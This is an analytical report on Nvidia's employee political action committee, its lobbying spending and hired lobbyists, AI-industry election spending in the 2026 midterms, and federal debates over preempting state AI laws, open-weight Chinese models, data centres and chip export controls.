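The estimate below excludes foreign nationals and staff outside the restricted class, whom Nvidia may not freely ask to give. It assumes that this leaves 15,000 of Nvidia's 19,000 US employees. The participation rates are also assumptions. The middle gift of $520 comes from the FEC's training example of a manager who gives $20 from each fortnightly pay cheque.

| Case | Share who give | Contributors | Average gift a year | Yearly receipts |
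|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 300 | $200 | $60,000 |
| Middle | 5% | 750 | $520 | $390,000 |
| High | 15% | 2,250 | $1,000 | $2,250,000 |

NVPAC is unlikely to match the participation rate of Nvidia's charity programme. About 37% of employees worldwide gave money or volunteered through that programme in the 2026 financial year. Contributions to a political fund are not tax-deductible, and some employees will dislike the fund's choices. Even if 37% of the 15,000 gave $520 each, NVPAC would receive about $2.9 million a year.

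A few rich contributors could affect the total more than the participation rate does. One hundred executives who each gave the $5,000 maximum would contribute $500,000, more than all 750 people in the middle case. Nvidia's share price has made many of its senior staff wealthy enough to easily afford this.

The high case seems unlikely given how much other technology companies' PACs raise. In recent election cycles, the committees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Intel have each raised very roughly between a few hundred thousand dollars and $1 million a year. Microsoft has more than 100,000 US employees, so even $1 million would be less than $10 per employee. At $10 each, Nvidia's 19,000 would give $190,000. Nvidia's employees may be richer on average, but its new committee has no established contributors. It therefore seems most likely to raise $150,000 to $500,000 a year once it is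 fully running.

At $390,000 a year, NVPAC could give the multicandidate maximum of $10,000 to 78 candidates over a two-year election cycle. It would have had much less to give in 2026, because someone who started giving $20 per fortnightly pay cheque in early September would have contributed only about $80 by election day. If 750 people had done so, NVPAC would have raised $60,000, enough for 17 contributions of $3,500. One-off gifts from executives would have raised money much faster before the midterms.

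## Nvidia's lobbying and the AI industry's election spending

Even if NVPAC raised $500,000 a year, the top of its likely range, that would be about a tenth of what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025. Nvidia pays for its lobbying with company money and must report the spending to Congress under a different law from the one that governs NVPAC.

### What a lobbying report counts

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a company with its own lobbyists to file a report every quarter. The report gives a single total for the company's lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the lobbyists, the bills and issues they worked on, and the agencies and chambers of Congress they contacted. The company does not have to name the officials its lobbyists met, say whether it supported or opposed a bill, or break down the total by issue.

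Nvidia's reported lobbying total should include lobbyists' pay, fees to outside lobbying firms and the share of trade association dues that pays for lobbying. The company reports election contributions separately, twice a year, including those made by any PAC it controls. NVPAC's 2026 contributions should therefore appear in the company's report due at the end of January 2027, as well as in the PAC's own reports to the FEC.

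The law counts an employee as a lobbyist only if she contacts officials about policy more than once and spends at least a fifth of her working time on lobbying over three months. Senior executives can therefore speak to officials without being listed as lobbyists. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists five lobbyists, but not Teter or the chief executive, Jensen Huang. Teter's absence does not in itself point to a violation, because short calls might take up much less than a fifth of his time. Nvidia should still include the cost of that time in its lobbying total.

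Companies can also choose between accounting methods. Nvidia (2026) used "method C", which follows the tax code's definition of lobbying. This definition includes state lobbying and campaigns that urge the public to contact lawmakers, but it covers fewer officials in the executive branch. It counts a call to the commerce secretary but usually not one to an official two or three levels below, even if that official oversees export licences. Nvidia's "federal" total may therefore include some state lobbying and omit some conversations about chip exports.

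In a resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, some Nvidia shareholders asked for separate figures on federal lobbying, lobbying in each state and payments to trade associations. Without these figures, they said, a shareholder has to search the federal records and those of all 50 states.

### How much Nvidia has spent

Nvidia spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and nearly eight times as much in 2025, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories*. Issue One is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics.

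| Period | Nvidia's reported lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $640,000 |
| First half of 2025 | about $1.6 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.9 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $1.46 million |
| **All of 2025** | **$4.97 million** |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.29 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.25 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | part of a combined $7.5 million with OpenAI and Anthropic |

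Some sources give the total for 2025 as $4.95 million. Nvidia seems to have corrected its fourth-quarter report, since the financial data company Quiver Quantitative first listed a filing of $1.44 million for that quarter and later one of $1.46 million. This $20,000 increase accounts for the difference between the totals. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry, uses the higher total.

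When Nvidia formed NVPAC in August 2026, coverage put the company's lobbying spending at more than $2.5 million. That was its total for the first half of 2026, $1.29 million in the first quarter and $1.25 million in the second. The $2.54 million was about 60% more than Nvidia spent in the first half of 2025, but about a quarter less than the $3.36 million it spent in the second half. The highest quarter in the table is the third quarter of 2025. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) noted that this was the first quarter in which Nvidia spent more than $1 million. Nvidia therefore formed its PAC after its lobbying spending had stopped growing, at least for a while.

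Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives the three companies' combined lobbying spending for the third quarter of 2026, which was 22% higher than in the second quarter. If Nvidia's spending rose at the same rate, it spent about $1.5 million, but the increase may have come mainly from the other two companies.

### Why some totals are higher

An outside lobbying firm files its own quarterly report, which shows how much each client paid it. If Nvidia pays a firm $120,000, that amount should appear as income in the firm's report and as part of Nvidia's expenses in its own. Adding the two reports together would count the $120,000 twice.

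The Project On Government Oversight's total probably includes some money counted in this way. If spending rose 22% to $7.5 million, the total for the second quarter was about $6.1 million. But the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million, according to figures in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The remaining $1.7 million most likely comes from payments to outside firms. The trend the Project On Government Oversight found is still useful if the group used the same method in both quarters.

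CBS News reported on 1 December 2026 that Teter had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's chip sales to China. It linked the effort to the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose board Teter had long sat on. Turner (2026) summarized the same story in *Brian Mast* and put the association's 2025 lobbying spending at $1.8 million and Nvidia's at nearly $5 million.

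Those two amounts come to about $6.8 million. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, Pritchard (2026) could not trace the other $3.7 million in the public filings. CBS may also have counted part of 2026, though this is only a guess. Adding Nvidia's spending for the first half of that year and the association's for the first quarter would bring the total to $9.8 million.

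The best single figure for Nvidia's lobbying in 2025 is the $4.97 million that the company itself reported. The $10.5 million figure overstates Nvidia's spending because the Semiconductor Industry Association also represents other chip companies, which help pay for its lobbying. Both organisations also lobby on matters besides China. According to Turner's summary, a former official of the association told CBS that Teter had "co-opted" it to fight stricter export controls. If so, Nvidia had more influence over the association than its dues alone would give it, but the association's whole budget still should not be counted as Nvidia's.

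Nvidia belongs to two other trade associations that lobby heavily. According to the Revolving Door Project, the Information Technology Innovation Council spent $2.88 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and TechNet spent $1.97 million. TechNet also works at the state level, where it has opposed restrictions on data centres in Colorado and New Jersey. A company can benefit from this work without publicly endorsing it. Nvidia says in its public policy document that belonging to an association does not mean it agrees with the association's position on any issue.

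### The lobbyists Nvidia hired

Outside lobbyists began representing Nvidia in December 2022, and the company registered its own employees as lobbyists on 31 March 2025. According to Turner, Nvidia had four lobbyists in 2022 and 34 in 2025. Most of the 34 must work for outside firms, since the company's own reports list so few.

Nvidia had five in-house lobbyists at the start of 2026. Ned Finkle was the vice president for external affairs, and the other four had worked in government, which gave Nvidia connections to offices in both parties. Zachary Isakowitz had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Republican who for part of that time chaired the House committee responsible for export controls. David Shahoulian had been chief counsel to Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, and later an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. Stewart Barber and Flynn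 Rico-Johnson had between them worked for a Republican senator and two Democratic members of Congress.

Nvidia added outside lobbying firms in the summer of 2025. The Vogel Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) took effect on 5 August and covered semiconductor trade and AI. The firm's team for Nvidia included a former deputy chief of staff to the US Trade Representative. The Vogel Group (2025) reported $40,000 in income from Nvidia for the rest of that quarter, about eight weeks.

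BGR Government Affairs took Nvidia on as a client nine days after the Vogel Group did. BGR Government Affairs (2026) reported $120,000 for the fourth quarter of 2025 and listed five lobbyists. Two of them had been senior aides to Roger Wicker, the Republican senator who chairs the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Nvidia lobbied on the bill that quarter.

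Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, registered ten lobbyists for Nvidia, according to the tracking site Legis1. They included a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader and a former aide to the Republican majority leader. The unofficial site Congress.wiki also lists the Nickles Group, with $320,000 from Nvidia across four filings.

If these amounts are typical, BGR, the Vogel Group and the Nickles Group together cost Nvidia about $240,000 a quarter. That sum, which excludes Brownstein's fees, is about a sixth of the total Nvidia reported for the end of 2025. So most of the money probably went on Nvidia's own staff, their overheads and trade association dues, even though most of the lobbyists were outsiders.

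### The bills and issues in Nvidia's filings

The trade section of Nvidia's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 lists three bills on foreign access to advanced chips: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. It also lists the defence bill for the 2027 financial year and the Commerce Department's export regulations. Nvidia's lobbyists raised these matters with both chambers of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and several White House offices, including the National Security Council.

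The report's four other headings are energy, labour and competition, the computer industry, and defence. Under these, Nvidia listed broad subjects such as quantum computing, workforce development and chip design, and said it had not lobbied on any specific legislation. In its filing for the previous quarter, Nvidia also named legislation only under trade, where it listed the Chip Security Act and the 2026 defence bill.

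These subjects overlap heavily with the fields that Nvidia listed for employees as NVPAC's concerns, but the filings give a better idea of the company's priorities. Export controls were one of five items in the message to staff, but they were the only subject on which Nvidia named any bills in that quarter's lobbying report. Nvidia may well have had a strong interest in domestic AI rules too, since its lobbyists discussed AI under every heading.

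### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta compare

| Lobbying in 2026 | Nvidia | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $1.29 million | $1 million | $1.6 million | about $7 million |
| Second quarter | $1.25 million | $1.2 million | $1.97 million | $5.99 million |

The first-quarter amounts for the two AI developers come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta's first-quarter amount is an estimate from The Next Web, which reported that the company's spending fell 15% to $5.99 million in the second quarter. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company.

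Anthropic spent more than Nvidia on lobbying in both the first and second quarters. OpenAI spent $50,000 less than Nvidia in the second quarter. The Next Web's headline that OpenAI and Anthropic "now out-lobby Nvidia" is therefore true of Anthropic and of the two companies combined, but not of OpenAI alone. In 2025, OpenAI spent $2.99 million, much less than Nvidia.

Meta's lobbying covers many subjects besides AI, including children's safety online, privacy and digital taxes, so its total is a poor measure of its spending on AI policy. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for 111 lobbyists in the second quarter and Meta paid for 86, according to Issue One. Nvidia's lobbying operation is small by comparison, especially for a company whose market value has passed $5 trillion.

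Companies on this list can also lobby against each other. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) listed export controls first among Anthropic's lobbying subjects. Anthropic has publicly argued for strict limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia has argued for looser ones. A combined total for AI companies therefore includes spending on both sides of the issue that matters most to Nvidia.

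### Gifts from the company and its executives

Lobbying totals also exclude donations that may please an administration. Nvidia gave $1 million in company money to Trump's 2025 inauguration, and federal law sets no limit on such gifts. The Revolving Door Project contends that the donation earned Huang a prime place at the ceremony.

Nvidia also helped pay for the new White House ballroom. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to the company about the donation on 3 December 2025. In reply, Finkle (2025) confirmed that Nvidia had given to the Trust for the National Mall, a charity that works with the National Park Service, in support of the "new facility". Finkle called the gift "purely charitable" and nonpartisan, and did not state the amount. The gift does not appear in the FEC's records of campaign contributions because the recipient is a charity.

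The Revolving Door Project attributes the ballroom donation to Huang personally, but Finkle's letter is better evidence because it comes from Nvidia, which made the gift. The Project also says Huang paid $1 million to have dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida club. If so, that payment was separate from Nvidia's two donations.

Two Nvidia vice presidents gave their own money to the Republican National Committee. Herald Economy put the amount at $443,000, but this figure may need checking because it is exactly the most that one person could give a national party committee in a year. In 2025 and 2026, the annual limit was $44,300 for general use plus $132,900 for each of the committee's three special accounts.

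Two people's combined gifts are unlikely to equal exactly one person's limit of $443,000. More probably, each vice president gave the maximum, for a total of $886,000, or one of them gave nearly all of the $443,000. A search of the FEC's public database, which lists the party's donors by name and employer, would show what each gave. Either way, an executive who gives the party $443,000 gives as much as 88 employees who each give NVPAC the yearly maximum.

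### Nvidia's contributions policy before NVPAC

Nvidia's written policy of September 2025 allowed it to support political organisations, campaigns, candidates and causes within the law. The company could not give to federal candidates, so the permission to support candidates could apply only in states that let companies contribute. Nvidia promised to publish a report on any such contributions twice a year.

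Nvidia's political spending, lobbying and new trade association memberships all needed approval from Finkle, the vice president for external affairs, and Teter, the general counsel. Both men were also among the company's most active representatives in Washington. This overlap is common in large companies, but it means that the approval requirement was a check on junior staff rather than on the lobbying operation itself.

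Nvidia's promise to publish its political contributions may not cover the ballroom donation. The donation used company funds, so under the policy both officials should have approved it. But Nvidia could leave it out of the report if it regards the gift as charitable rather than political.

The policy did not mention a company PAC. It covered company funds and exempted employees' own contributions, so it is unclear whether it applies to NVPAC, which gives away employees' money as Nvidia's appointees decide. Nvidia could remove the doubt by adding NVPAC's contributions to its report, as many companies with PACs do.

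### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs, which can take unlimited money from companies but cannot give to candidates, spent far more on the midterms than NVPAC could have. By late October 2026, groups that favour the AI industry had spent more than $29 million for or against candidates, with $18.5 million spent on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Groups sceptical of AI had spent $21 million, about half for candidates and half against.

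These totals are probably too low, because Rouhandeh's article appeared four days before the election and excludes nonprofits that do not have to disclose their donors. It also covers congressional races, while some of the industry's money was meant for the states. For example, Issue One (2025) reported that Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to two super PACs, one called Meta California.

Leading the Future is the best-known super PAC on the industry's side. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports one national set of AI rules instead of different rules in each state. At least three super PACs with money from large technology companies started in that quarter, according to Issue One.

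Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a committee that supports Trump. The newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* calls it the president's political action committee, but it must be a super PAC, because an ordinary PAC could take no more than $5,000 a year from each of them. The couple gave their own money, so the donation is not part of OpenAI's spending.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group opposes overriding state AI laws unless Congress passes strong federal protections. It also supports export controls on AI chips, so some of the industry's election money in 2026 went toward opposing Nvidia's position.

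The industry's allies spent $4.5 million to help Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, more than three times as much as they spent on any other candidate. She had been in the Senate only since July, when she took the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, and had little record on AI. Rouhandeh attributes the spending to the industry trying to save a friendly senator in a close race. Her opponent attacked her as "Data Center Darline", and the two candidates were tied at 48% in a poll on 28 October.

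AI-sceptical groups spent most heavily against Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio who trailed by 2.6 points in an average of late polls. Husted had welcomed data centres to Ohio as lieutenant governor. The groups kept attacking him even after he changed position as a senator and sponsored a bill to stop households paying for the grid upgrades that AI data centres need.

Neither race is a good test of what the money achieved. Both sides spent the most on races that were already close, so a defeat for Graham or Husted would not show whether the spending had worked. Voters also had other concerns, including the cost of living and a war.

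NVPAC could have given Graham at most $3,500 for the general election. It would have needed more than 1,280 such contributions to match what the industry's allies spent on her race. But it could have given the money directly to her campaign, which could have spent it however it liked.

### Employee-funded committees at other companies

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Intel already had PACs when Nvidia formed its own. Meta's PAC gives employees' contributions to candidates, and the company also gives its own money to super PACs.

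Anthropic reportedly registered an employee-funded committee, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. It operates under the same law as NVPAC. Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about chip exports, but their committees may still give to some of the same candidates, since both companies want to be heard by the members of Congress who write the rules on AI and trade.

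## The federal AI rules under debate

When NVPAC registered in August 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on AI. Much of the debate was about whether a federal law should override the AI laws that states had been passing. The Trump administration was also considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and politicians in both parties were under pressure over data centres.

### How preemption works

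Preemption means a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same matter. If a state requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, Congress could replace that deadline with a national one. It could also bar states from setting any deadline and leave developers with no duty to report.

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. The Senate rejected a similar pause by 99 votes to 1 that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*, and supporters failed in December to add one to the annual defence bill.

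A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress, or a federal agency using powers Congress gave it, must override the law, or a court must strike it down. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore mostly directs officials to use the courts, federal grants and regulatory agencies against state laws.

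### The executive order and its task force

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The preemption argument is hard to win while few federal AI rules exist for a state law to conflict with.

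The order also directed the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with a listed law would lose access to part of the remaining money in a federal broadband programme. The order directed other agencies to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such a law.

The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state law. The White House argued that a state forces a company to deceive its customers when it makes the company's AI model change a truthful answer. Its example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July 2026 cited the same law even though Colorado had already repealed it.

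In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in someone else's case. This was a smaller step than suing Minnesota.

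The order does not seem to have deterred many states. Six months after Trump signed it, they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The White House also wanted Congress to pass a national law, and the order directed two presidential advisers to draft a recommendation. They could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, a state's own use of AI, or data centres (apart from general permitting reforms). These limits do not bind Congress.

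### The main bills

The broadest bill is H.R. 5388, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, which Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced in September 2025. For five years, it would stop states and local governments from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still enforce general criminal laws, laws that make AI easier to deploy, and rules for their own purchases of AI.

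States could also enforce any provision that carries a criminal penalty. A state that had to stop fining employers for using biased hiring software might therefore be able to keep the rule by making violations a crime.

Baumgartner's office, in *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025), described the bill as a moratorium on new state mandates that preserves basic consumer protection laws. But the bill's text also bars the enforcement of existing laws, and it has no specific exception for consumer protection. A general law against fraud might survive because it does not single out AI, but the courts would probably have to decide.

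Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. For three years, it would override state laws on the development of AI models but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, ArcaMax reported.

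The line between development and use is clear in that case. It is also clear for a law that makes employers tell job applicants when software has screened them, because that law concerns use. A rule that a chatbot must remind people it is not human is harder to classify, because a developer might have to train the model differently to comply.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with four other sponsors from both parties. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold meant to include only the most advanced models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the larger of these developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. The summary defines a catastrophic risk as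 one that could, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The commerce secretary could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent risk of this kind. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only if the secretary made a new finding. In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The sponsors aimed this clause at frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

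Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating their own bill with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still divided over who should test the models.

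| Proposal | What it would override | What it would leave to states | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 5388 | Most state regulation of AI, for five years | Criminal penalties, laws that ease AI use, state purchasing | In a House subcommittee since December 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on using or deploying AI | Draft, June 2026 |
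| FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers about catastrophic risk | General laws, rules for users, protection of minors, state purchasing | In House committees, September 2026 |
| Senate negotiations | State AI laws, extent unknown | Unknown | No published text, September 2026 |

H.R. 5388 had no cosponsors by spring 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 5388*, so it is best read as a statement of what some Republicans want. The FRONTIER Act has a better chance of passing because it has support from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

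No preemption law appears to have passed by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then will have to be reintroduced. Many of the members who would vote on a new version won their seats in the first election after NVPAC registered.

### One national rule or many state laws

Supporters of a national rule argue that a company selling software across the country could face 50 sets of requirements. A large developer can hire lawyers for each state, but a start-up with ten employees probably cannot. This is a good argument against differing state rules on common products such as hiring software, but a weaker one against safety laws for frontier models, because very few start-ups train them.

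State laws on frontier AI may also differ less than the argument assumes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared them in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that the strictest proposals had failed, while the modest ones that became law resembled what companies were already doing. That makes preemption less urgent, though it also gives Congress a model to copy.

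Another argument for a national rule is that a large state can effectively regulate the whole country. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for California, so people in Spokane may get a product shaped by a legislature they did not elect. Baumgartner warned against letting "California or Brussels write the rules for us". Defenders of state laws can answer that Congress could have set a national standard at any time and has not done so.

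The best argument for state AI laws is that nobody would regulate the risks they address if Congress canceled them without adopting rules of its own. The American Civil Liberties Union objected to Trump's order partly on this ground, arguing that states play a critical role in keeping AI safe and free of discrimination, Tech Policy Press reported. States can also test different approaches before Congress imposes one on the whole country.

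The FRONTIER Act would replace the state rules with federal ones. Companies could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and state attorneys general could help enforce the law. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". H.R. 5388, by contrast, would require a federal action plan but impose no safety duties on developers.

The Institute for Law & AI opposed the Great American AI Act as drafted but favoured a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Its position suggests that many critics would accept preemption in return for a strong enough federal law, though they would disagree about how strong it must be. A standard that seems adequate in 2026 could also be out of date within a few years.

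### Nvidia's position on state AI laws

Jensen Huang has publicly opposed state regulation of AI. The Revolving Door Project says he urged Congress on 3 December 2025 not to allow it, and that Trump issued his executive order later that week. The order came eight days later, and Republicans had been trying to preempt state AI laws since the spring, so the timing is poor evidence that Huang caused it.

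In its quarterly filing of 26 August 2026, Nvidia warned investors that state laws could raise its compliance costs and affect its ability to train and release its own models. It added that AI rules could delay its customers' systems and reduce the number of new customers. The FRONTIER Act could affect Nvidia through its customers even if Nvidia never trained a model large enough for the Act to cover it directly. For example, if the commerce secretary suspended a customer's next model for 90 days, the customer might postpone an order for chips.

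This does not show that Nvidia opposes the FRONTIER Act. A company that dislikes state laws might welcome a bill that limits them, even one that burdens some of its customers. Nvidia's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 listed no bill on state AI laws, although one such bill, H.R. 5388, was then before Congress. Herald Economy did not mention state laws among Nvidia's likely reasons for forming NVPAC.

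### The dispute over open-weight models

The Chinese model families DeepSeek (made by the company of the same name), Qwen (made by Alibaba) and Kimi (made by the start-up Moonshot AI) are among the best-known open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A US company that downloads Qwen can run it on its own computers, change it, and keep using it even if Alibaba withdraws it.

Moonshot's release of the powerful Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed officials in Washington. News of a renewed push to ban Chinese models emerged around 20 July, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026). The White House was still debating its response later that week, so it was unclear what a ban would cover.

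Earlier proposals differ in how much they would restrict. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, introduced in the House in 2025, would keep DeepSeek's software off federal employees' devices. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced the same year would ban imports of Chinese AI technology. A start-up that rents Nvidia chips to run Qwen for its customers could continue under the first bill but probably not under the second.

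Supporters of restrictions cite accusations that Chinese developers copy the leading US models, for instance by training their own models on those models' answers. They also point out that users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and that the developer cannot recall it if someone finds a dangerous flaw. A ban would stop law-abiding companies from using Kimi K3, but anyone who already had a copy could keep running it in secret.

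The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia published on its website. The letter compares open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang promoted it in his first post on X, where he wrote that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity. On copying, the signatories accepted that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models were a legitimate concern. In the version Microsoft posted, they asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of sweeping restrictions.

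The letter began with 25 signatories, none of which sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that there were 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon and OpenAI. OpenAI's signature makes it harder to describe the dispute as between companies that sell closed models and companies that do not. Anthropic had not signed when Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) covered the letter on 26 July.

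Accounts differ on who was behind the letter. Semafor called it Huang's letter, and Herald Economy wrote that he had in effect led it, while Willison credited Microsoft with organising it. Huang was its most prominent promoter, but he may not have written it.

Semafor and Willison read the letter as an attempt to prevent government restrictions. The letter does not name China, so by itself it is weak evidence of Nvidia's position on Chinese models. Better evidence came days later, when Huang warned US officials against banning Chinese open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns US officials about banning Chinese open-weight models*).

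Nvidia said in its August filing that restrictions on its ability to provide products that support other companies' models, including applications built on DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi, "could have a material impact" on its business. In such a filing, "material" means large enough to matter to investors. Nvidia did not estimate the loss or predict that the government would impose restrictions.

The August filing was still Nvidia's most recent quarterly report in early December. The company had missed the deadline for the next one after finding serious weaknesses in its internal controls, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. The filing's financial figures therefore warrant some caution. The weaknesses matter much less for what Nvidia said about open models, which matches Huang's public statements.

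### Why a chip seller gains from free models

Nvidia told investors that demand for open models promotes the use of its products around the world. A free model still needs a computer to run on. Suppose a company can spend $100,000 a year on AI, and half of what it pays for a closed model covers computing. If it switches to a free model of similar quality, it can spend nearly $100,000 on computing. Some of the extra money will probably go to Nvidia, whether the company buys chips or rents them from a cloud provider.

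Open models also bring Nvidia more customers. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading closed model, and Nvidia has listed as a risk that customers will develop their own alternatives to its chips. A hospital or bank that downloads an open model such as Qwen is very unlikely to design a chip for it. Nvidia also releases free models itself, including Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August 2026. Huang argues that free AI means more demand for chips (International Business Times, *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model*, 2026).

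Huang's argument leaves out the risk that free Chinese models could reduce Nvidia's own sales. Developers of closed models are among the largest users of its chips. One AI company, which Nvidia did not name, accounted for a "meaningful" share of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027 through purchases of cloud services. If that company lost paying customers to the free models, it would have less money to spend on computing. Nvidia acknowledged that developers of open models also need revenue to keep investing in computing.

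Nvidia seems to believe the gains are larger. It is well placed to judge because it can see who buys its chips, but it also has a reason to tell officials that a ban would be costly.

### Data centres and their power supply

State and local governments make most decisions about where to build data centres, but federal officials can speed up federal permits. In July 2025, Trump ordered them to do so for large data centres.

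The main AI bills would barely change who makes these decisions. The draft Great American AI Act included provisions on the energy efficiency of data centres, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). H.R. 5388 would require the White House to look for ways to remove state and local barriers, including zoning and permitting. The bill's definition of an AI system includes hardware, so a developer might argue that a state moratorium on data centres counts as regulation of AI. A court could easily reject this, because a moratorium restricts a building and its power use regardless of what the computers inside do.

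Senator Jon Husted's bill would stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. These can include power lines and substations that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Without the bill, a utility can spread that cost across all its customers' bills. The bill would raise costs for data centre companies, but it might also reduce opposition from people who live nearby.

By 2026, public opposition to data centres had stopped or delayed projects and become an issue in Senate races. This is evidence of intense opposition in particular places, but not of what most Americans think, because people who live near a proposed site have much more reason to protest than others do.

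Nvidia warned investors in August that power shortages, permitting, government action or community opposition could delay or prevent the construction of data centres. Such delays can cost Nvidia more than lost chip sales, because it has leased data centre space that it intends to pass on to others and has guaranteed leases at a campus where OpenAI is to be the tenant. If a project runs late or a tenant cannot pay, Nvidia may have to cover some of the cost.

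The Revolving Door Project links Nvidia to the fight against state restrictions through the company's trade associations. One of them, TechNet, claims it got the outcome it wanted on 87% of the 808 state bills it worked on in 2025. The figure probably overstates TechNet's influence, because most state bills fail and a group that opposes many of them will usually get the outcome it wants. TechNet's opposition to state limits on data centres fits Nvidia's commercial interest but does not show that Nvidia holds the same position.

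## Export controls and Nvidia's dispute with Congress over China

By December 2026 Congress was close to taking away part of the president's power to decide which Nvidia chips a Chinese company may buy.

### How the controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues licences, consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy. A licence permits a particular export to a particular buyer, often with conditions on how the buyer uses the goods.

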